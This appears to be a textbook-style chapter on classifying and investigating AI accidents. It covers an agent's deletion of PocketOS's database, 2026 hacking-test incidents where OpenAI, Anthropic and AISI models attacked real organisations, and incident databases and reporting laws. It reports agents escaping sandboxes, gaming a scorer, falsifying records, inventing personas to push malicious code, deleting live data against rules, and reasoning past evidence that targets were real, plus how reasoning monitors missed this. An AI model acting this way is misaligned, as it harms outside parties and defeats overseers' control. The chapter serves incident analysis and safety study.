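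On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a practice copy of the company's systems, when its login details failed to match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. For this it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also be used to delete live data. The volume held both the live database and the backups, and Railway's system deleted it in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

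The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

The deleted data could be recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, an ABC News report, quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who agree that Railway restored everything within 30 minutes once Cooper got involved on the Sunday. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, says the company keeps disaster backups at another site and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.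 Crane's post predates the recovery, so stories that rely on it alone make the loss look permanent.

Other press accounts get basic facts wrong. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says that Anthropic operates Cursor, while Leib calls Cursor Railway's code editor. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud. Crane and Railway agree that it was a Railway token, though they had good reason to blame each other.

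Crane and Abdelwahab agree less about how far the token's permissions can be limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token, down to one for a single project and environment, but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice between them obvious.

Crane also asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a written confession. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a commentary on a site for programmers, rejects it as evidence and blames the unrestricted key stored in plain text. The objection seems right, because a model asked for its reasons will write plausible ones whether or not they describe what produced the action. The log of commands is much better evidence,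 though it doesn't settle why the model chose deletion.

The accident fits at least four of the six categories:

| What failed | Evidence at PocketOS | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The agent deleted storage as a step towards fixing a login problem | Anthropic and Cursor |
| Permissions and setup | A token with full access sat in an unrelated file, and the backups shared a volume with the data | PocketOS and Railway |
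| Monitoring and control | Deletion was immediate and needed no confirmation | Railway |
| Over-reliance | Crane trusted written rules against destructive actions, and told ABC News "I thought we were protected" | PocketOS, and Cursor, which advertised the protection |

It might be a robustness failure as well, but mismatched login details are hardly an exotic input for a coding agent.

The best single row for this accident is permissions and setup, because a narrower token would have stopped the deletion whatever the model did. Railway's own remedy belongs in the monitoring row. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company extended that delay to requests from programs. Two similar accidents also point to the setup. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the PocketOS accident with those of the software founder whose agent on the coding platform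 Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze, and of DataTalks.Club, whose agent worked from an outdated record of its systems and deleted the database and its automatic backups. In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer that the agent could not reach.

That explains why the harm stayed limited, but not why the agents acted as they did. A developer that files all three cases under "permissions" has no reason to ask why its model ignores explicit rules, so it makes sense to record the model's behaviour too, even when a better setup would have been enough to prevent the accident.

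### Cause, stage or harm

The categories so far sort accidents by cause, which is the most useful approach for preventing them. Hoffmann similarly argues that performance tests can reduce the system's errors but don't help when a supervisor has stopped paying attention. However, outsiders often can't see the cause. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) notes that reports may contain little technical information, and its annotators infer likely causes with help from similar past incidents and from experts. This is sensible, but it tends to make new accidents look more like earlier ones than they are.

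Accidents can also be sorted by life-cycle stage, such as design, training, testing or use. Grey and Segerie mention a scheme from MIT that records whether a risk emerges during development or after deployment. Sorting by stage helps a company that wants to know which of its checks should have caught the fault. It works badly when the fault and the harm are far apart in time. The furniture company's shortcut appeared months before the deletion, so an assessor has to decide which date counts.

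Sorting accidents by kind of harm needs the least inside knowledge. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its news monitor, records harm to property and to communities that relied on the service. An insurer or a regulator can count such entries to see who is being harmed. But the entry would record the same harm if an employee's typing error had deleted the data through an AI tool, so it is of very little use to an engineer trying to find out what failed.

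An assessor can record all three in separate columns, but mixing them in one list causes problems. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) has one class for models that make things up and another for legal liability. Two of its incidents involve invented legal advice or citations, and both people who coded them chose legal liability, so a count of made-up answers based on those labels will miss both cases.

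### Whether two people would choose the same category

If coders disagree about where accidents belong, the count in each category depends on who did the counting. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of cases on which two coders agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses the category. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

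Correcting for chance matters most for rare categories, as *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) shows. Two annotators sorted 300 records by how people had responded to an incident. They agreed on 97% of the records about whether courts or police had intervened, and on the same share about whether anyone had introduced protections against conflicts of interest. Kappa was 0.91 for the first question but 0.17 for the second, where almost all the agreement came from 290 records in which neither annotator found such protections. Both annotators found them in one record and they disagreed on nine, with one annotator finding three cases in total and the other eight.

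Published agreement figures are mostly higher for categories of failure. Wang and colleagues report kappas between 0.74 and 0.93 for their 12 failure modes, based on 139 incidents that two of them coded independently. But those two had written the definitions and revised them more than 16 times, so other coders using the same codebook might well agree less. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports 0.89 for engineers who sorted service outages into four root causes. They coded only 31 incidents twice, and presumably knew far more about each one than a newspaper reader would.

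*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, offers the most telling comparison because the same coders classified both harm and failure. On a random sample of 150 incidents, their agreement was acceptable for kinds of harm but only moderate for failure modes. This is unsurprising, since journalists can usually report who was hurt but often have to guess why.

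Some figures for agreement between coders come from too few cases to mean much. The two coders in *Evaluation Blindness* agreed on all 20 incidents. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three designers of a taxonomy of AI security incidents tested it on five incidents, and their agreement index averaged 0.71.

High agreement between coders doesn't make a label correct. If two coders both read a mistaken report that the PocketOS agent used an Amazon key, they will agree perfectly and send the warning to the wrong company. Kumar and colleagues report no kappa because their second reviewer could see the first one's labels. For 390 of their 487 records, they could not tell from the sources whether any safeguard worked. They also marked 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent had acted. By their labels, real harm occurred in 33% of the cases in which an agent acted, but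 that share could be anywhere from 27% to 42%, depending on how one settles the debatable records.

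## Finding the causes of an accident: the AI testing incidents of 2026

Outsiders often have to guess at the causes of an accident. But in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published long accounts of their own incidents, for which they had the systems' logs. In each case, models taking a hacking test had acted against real companies or people outside the test. Anthropic's case is the most instructive because the company published one explanation in July and a substantially different one six weeks later.

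### The steps of an investigation

An investigator first preserves the evidence. At the furniture company, the investigator copies the agent's log, its instructions, its permissions and the test folder before anyone removes the shortcut. The investigator then reconstructs a timeline, which often starts long before the harm. Here it starts months earlier, when somebody created the shortcut.

The next step is to separate the event that set off the harm (the trigger) from the conditions that allowed it or made it worse (the contributing causes). At the furniture company, the trigger was the request to empty the folder, and everything else that failed was a contributing cause.

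An explanation at this stage is only a guess, so the investigator tests it. If the company thinks the wording of the request was the cause, it can run the task on a copy of the files a hundred times with the old wording and a hundred times with a new one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating models, explains that this step matters because a harmful action may have an innocent cause, so it doesn't prove that a model is misaligned, and because the remedy depends on the cause. A simple text filter might be enough for a misunderstanding, but a model deliberately subverting its limits will find a way round the filter. Finally, someone fixes the causes and tries to reproduce the accident to check that it can't happen again.

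The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, lined up one behind another, each with holes. Some holes are mistakes people make on the day, and others are older weaknesses, such as a badly set permission or an alarm that nobody watches. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up, so investigators rarely stop at one cause. The comparison fits AI agents imperfectly, because a capable agent may actively search for weaknesses in the defences.

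### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous system of AI agents and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but didn't know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own.

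Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the test environment was meant to be sealed off from the internet, and some safeguards were disabled to show the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

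Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents tampering with the company's own research systems, but nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. Staff made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the first break-in, when they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

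OpenAI's timeline begins much earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training got a task that required files from the internet. It had no internet access, so it tried to get out through some shared software. Within a week, agents were using the same software to leave each other notes. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff said the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the shared software had crashed, responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the software offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents got out again the next day through a flaw nobody had known about.

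These near misses were useful warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The repair of 5 and 6 July fixed particular flaws in the software but did little about agents that kept searching for new ones. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know how much the agents' communication mattered. If investigators had asked why the agents were in the shared software at all, the test might have stayed closed.

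The agents' purpose took longer to establish. The Decoder reports that the goal was to steal test solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reached a different conclusion after analysing about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote and did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt for the research group Redwood Research. They found that many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but held back because they expected the scorer to check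 how they had obtained them. OpenAI apparently never built such a check.

This difference affects the remedy. If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have solved much of the problem by storing the answers more securely. If Wijk and colleagues are right, checking beforehand that each task is possible looks more useful, though it wouldn't remove a model's tendency to cheat when it gets stuck.

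OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and greatly reduced the research environment's access to the internet. Five days later it ended all use of the internal model. Its longer-term plan includes stronger isolation, automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training and a centralised incident response team. OpenAI also wants several independent controls for each security goal.

### Anthropic's July review

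OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two at first, and neither had detected anything.

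In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a security company's leaked credentials to get into that company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

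Irregular, a partner company of Anthropic, supplied all three tests. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and settings around a model. In Anthropic's view, the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

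Based on that diagnosis, the proposed fixes were to check every route to the internet before a test, monitor the tests better, supervise partners more closely and tell the model which systems it may attack. These were sensible, but the July post already contained facts that fitted the diagnosis badly. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and had carried on. Mythos 5 had written early in its run that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, but had then reasoned that it was not real. Anthropic said that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what the company wanted, but treated this as secondary.

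### The AI Security Institute's August report

The next case involved the same model in a different test. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, says staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it had lasted about three days, far less than in Anthropic's case.

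AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge, in 122 runs. It found 19 actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

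In this case, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. It hadn't told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to think that the challenge had no permitted solution. That mistake doesn't explain the whole incident, because AISI compared the runs and found similar behaviour in some where the agent had everything it needed.

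The test also ran with nobody watching it, and the alert came from general security monitoring. An expert quoted in Scientific American considers missing monitoring the common failure and says, "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI has since introduced live monitoring. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it checks that every task has a permitted solution.

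### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

On 9 September Anthropic revised its July account, which had relied largely on the models' written reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do next. In that text the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. The founder of PocketOS made a similar mistake when he treated his agent's apology as a confession.

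Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The September account also reports that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records, which the July post did not mention.

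Anthropic now named two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, where a model reads the evidence selectively in a way that justifies what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm. Most of the evidence concerns Mythos 5.

In one experiment, investigators showed each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, without context, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies rated 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output clearly stated this about 1% of the time. The model could therefore recognise the real internet, but something about being in the middle of the task stopped it from doing so.

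Investigators also replayed the incident, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the harmful software, that share had fallen to nearly zero, even though evidence that the internet was real had accumulated. Acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27% when the question was presented as a private note that no operator would see, but Anthropic does not consider this effect large.

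The strongest evidence against the July explanation came from resampling, in which investigators edit what the model has just seen and let it continue from there many times. When they strengthened the signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, about the same as before. If the model had gone ahead because of an honest mistake about its surroundings, correcting the mistake should have changed that rate more.

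One variation partly supports the earlier account. When the edited text stated outright that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. It seems that Mythos 5 wouldn't knowingly attack a real target in those circumstances, but would accept almost any reason to doubt that a target was real. Reminders of the rules quickly became less effective: one to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.

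The same method cast doubt on the encouraging result from July. When Anthropic replayed the run in which the newest model had stopped its attack, the model kept attacking in most of the replays, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance.

### What the simulated replications can prove

Resampling begins in the middle of an incident, after the model has started to misbehave, and that earlier misbehaviour may make further misbehaviour more likely. Anthropic therefore also built simulations of the incidents and ran several models through them. In a hacking challenge with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took comparable actions about 30% of the time.

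In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This limits what the figures show, because a model that has recognised the test and one that is making excuses will write much the same thing, and the test can't distinguish them. A lower rate of harmful actions may also mean only that the newer models recognise tests more often.

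AISI ran replications of its own incident and published the results on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 often called its targets simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. To reduce the ambiguity about what it believed, they asked the model directly about its situation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model says it knows it is in a simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts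 to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

The experiments, and to a lesser extent AISI's incident, support the September explanation better than the July one. A faulty setting can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour if the model does similar things where internet access is intended. The July explanation was more incomplete than false. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended. In Reason's terms, the setting and the model's behaviour were holes in different slices.

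The two explanations imply different risks. If the settings were to blame, the danger is largely confined to badly built tests and ends when they are fixed. If the model reasons its way past warning signs, it could do so in other work too. Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude is not told to carry out a cyberattack and other safeguards are running. Its test of new monitors suggests some caution about the safeguards. These monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on that reasoning and wrongly classified everything as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably.

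Nobody has yet found where the biased reasoning came from. Anthropic examined its training back to the Claude 4 models and found no single root cause, meaning an underlying fault whose removal would have prevented the rest. The bias did not increase during the parts of training that Anthropic examined. It has generally become rarer in newer models, and extra alignment training seems to reduce it. Anthropic has added tests for both faults to its pre-release checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers other changes, including stricter requirements for outside partners that test models without safeguards.

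### Why developers should not investigate alone

A developer can access the evidence faster than anyone else, but has good reasons to want a quick and comforting answer. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* lists financial, competitive, reputational and political pressures, and argues that they may leave the organisation closest to the evidence the least prepared to judge it independently. Anthropic's July post fits this pattern fairly well. The company published it a week after starting the review, and its explanation was more favourable to the model than the later one. But Anthropic corrected itself publicly and in great detail, which it could have avoided. It might not have found the fourth incident when it did if METR had not requested transcripts.

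Victims can fill some of the gaps. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's short list. But a victim sees only what reached its own systems, so Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of actions without knowing whose model had taken them.

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and a partial one took place at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company's offices, spoke to nine researchers and answered seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its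 planned fixes. Their account therefore covers the agents' conduct in detail but includes very little about OpenAI itself.

Agents had experimented with falsifying their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. All of these were small, obvious trials, but the investigators couldn't rule out that an agent had later falsified records more subtly. The transcripts were also so long that AI agents had to do most of the reading, and the investigators expect that some of those agents' errors remain in the report.

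OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge a concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders next time, which they say affected their judgement calls about drafting and redactions but not their main conclusions. Similar terms applied when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

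METR's agreement with Anthropic about the hacking tests is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic also said in July that METR would be able to run the relevant models. This was impossible at OpenAI, because the company had encrypted the main model and locked it away, even from its own researchers. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous system, but Wijk and colleagues could only read what the model had written. They couldn't test whether the model would do the same thing again if they changed the evidence it was given, the kind of experiment that overturned Anthropic's first explanation.

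## Collecting records of accidents and near misses

Few accidents are as well documented as the testing incidents of 2026. For most others, assessors have to start from public databases, whose entries come mostly from news reports.

### The two main databases

Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database. In crowdsourced databases of this kind, editors filter the alleged incidents that the public submits and publish the rest (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). The AI Incident Database covers "harms or near harms", and its editors group all reports about the same event under one numbered incident. In September 2026 the newest report had a number just under 8,000 and the newest incident was number 1697, which suggests between four and five reports per incident. These numbers are identifiers rather than counts, but a copy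 of the whole database made on 27 July 2026 held 1,597 incidents (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*).

The OECD's monitor, launched in 2023, relies mostly on software that searches the web for media reports, groups those about the same event and classifies them. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the monitor added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, when the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents. The database has since grown by roughly 40 a month. The periods don't match exactly, but the monitor's monthly rate is about eight times the database's, although both are supposed to record the same kind of event. This is probably partly because a program can process far more articles than a few editors can.

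Neither total counts only accidents. The OECD's definition does not depend on intent, and the AI Incident Database lists errors and misuse together. Of the five newest incidents on the database's front page in September 2026, only one was an accident, in which an AI note-taker added a false claim of illegal drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. The others involved two police officers who tracked wives or girlfriends with a licence-plate reader, a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour, and an attacker who reportedly planned a stabbing with ChatGPT. Five entries are far too few to estimate what share of incidents are accidents. For AI agents, the collection by Kumar and colleagues is a slightly better guide. Safety failures with no attacker made up 19% of its records, but the collection also includes weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone.

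### Why these counts are not accident rates

An accident enters either database only if somebody makes it public. Chincholikar and Chawla note that internal failures, and failures that companies resolve quietly, are not systematically represented. If the furniture company restores its backup and tells nobody, neither database will include the deletion. The PocketOS incident is on record because the company's founder wrote a post about it. Press interest also changes over time. After July 2026, journalists were probably more likely to write about an agent that oversteps, so the count could rise even if agents behaved as before.

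The databases also lack any measure of exposure, such as how many times agents are run. Suppose they record 10 deletions by agents in one year and 20 in the next, while the number of clean-up runs worldwide grows from 100,000 to 400,000. The number of recorded accidents would double even though the rate per run halved, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000.

Errors also arise when reports are grouped into incidents. Press accounts of the PocketOS deletion disagreed about which company ran the coding tool, and software or a hurried editor could easily mistake two such accounts for two accidents. A single entry can also cover several losses. The OECD's monitor has one entry for Anthropic's models getting into three organisations' systems, which an insurer would surely count as three losses.

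Finally, the criteria for recording incidents change over time. The OECD published its formal definitions in 2024, a year after it launched the monitor. The AI Incident Database's editors also add old cases when a subject comes to their attention. One of the two police officers was arrested in 2022, but the editors added his case in September 2026, within days of the other officer's. A chart by date of entry would show a small rise in licence-plate abuse that month. Plotting incidents by the date they happened avoids this, though the counts for the most recent years will then always look too low.

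The databases are still good evidence that a kind of accident can happen, which makes them useful for listing hazards, but they are weaker evidence of why it happened. Wei and Heim find that the databases often lack the information needed to learn about safety, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. The companies that hold the logs mostly do not contribute.

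### What companies tell their investors

Another possible source is the reports that companies listed on US stock exchanges must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events filed in the following 12 months.

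Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, were specifically identifiable in the filings. One was the failure of Zillow's algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, which cost it about $304 million. Two concerned General Motors' driverless taxi unit, Cruise, and one was a lawsuit against Meta. For three more incidents, the filings mentioned a related legal consequence without clearly describing the event, but a second coder disagreed with all three labels. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same sort of technology or harm, and this language matched both in just 84 cases. The filings contained nothing related to the remaining 22 incidents.

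This doesn't show that any company broke the law. A listed company generally has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's wrong answer makes no visible difference to the accounts of a firm like Alphabet. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI appeared in a substantive disclosure. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, so the result mostly describes very large companies. It also leaves out 243 incidents at private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. An assessor who reads filings will therefore find a few accidents that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and almost none of the others.

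### Who must report what, and how fast

A legal duty to report could make records of the events it covers less dependent on journalists. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the United States has no general federal duty of this kind. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it important to investors, and every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to tell the public. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer reports that it then put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

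The states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which are the models that take the most computing power to train. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
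- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois both take effect at the start of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both laws use essentially the same definition as California but set a shorter deadline.

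The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". These are deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that a first report may have gaps as long as the developer records them.

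| Rule | Report to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | The Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
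| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The California Legislature set the two Californian deadlines in SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives New York's 72-hour deadline, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the 24-hour one.

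The furniture company's deletion would go unreported under all of these rules because nobody was hurt, the loss was small, and the duty to report falls on the model's developer, who might never hear about it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, see the same problem with open models, which people can download and run where the developer can't observe them. They want reporting duties to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a system.

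### What a harm-based trigger misses

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's wording makes that understandable, since three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none occurred. The fourth is closer, because some agents tampered with OpenAI's own research systems, but it requires both deception of the developer and a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

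Like the harm-based definitions, this trigger depends mostly on how an event ended. That makes sense for responding to emergencies, but it excludes most of the evidence useful for predicting accidents. The escapes from OpenAI's test environment in May and June were warnings of the July break-in, but they caused even less harm than it did. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

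When companies have no duty to report an incident, they choose when to disclose it. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the notice to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. A shorter deadline in SB 53 would not have changed either case, because the deadline applies only to events that qualify for reporting under the law.

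The EU's rules are less clear. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think the AI Act's definition of a reportable incident arguably didn't cover it, and that the Commission's guidance, which includes cybersecurity breaches, isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Since lawyers disagree about even the best-known case of the year, a company with a reason not to report an incident will probably find a legal argument for staying silent.

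In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposed trigger, which is "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement because it covers some near misses. But the trigger would still leave out Anthropic's 20 visa applications, where the model only filled in a public form.

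### How aviation uses near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

Partly in response, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 and had the space agency NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send in reports of near misses. NASA's analysts read them, phone the reporter if something is unclear, remove identifying details, issue warnings about urgent hazards and put the reports in a public database.

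The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, except where there was an accident or a crime. When the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who filed a report within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person has a clean record for the previous five years.

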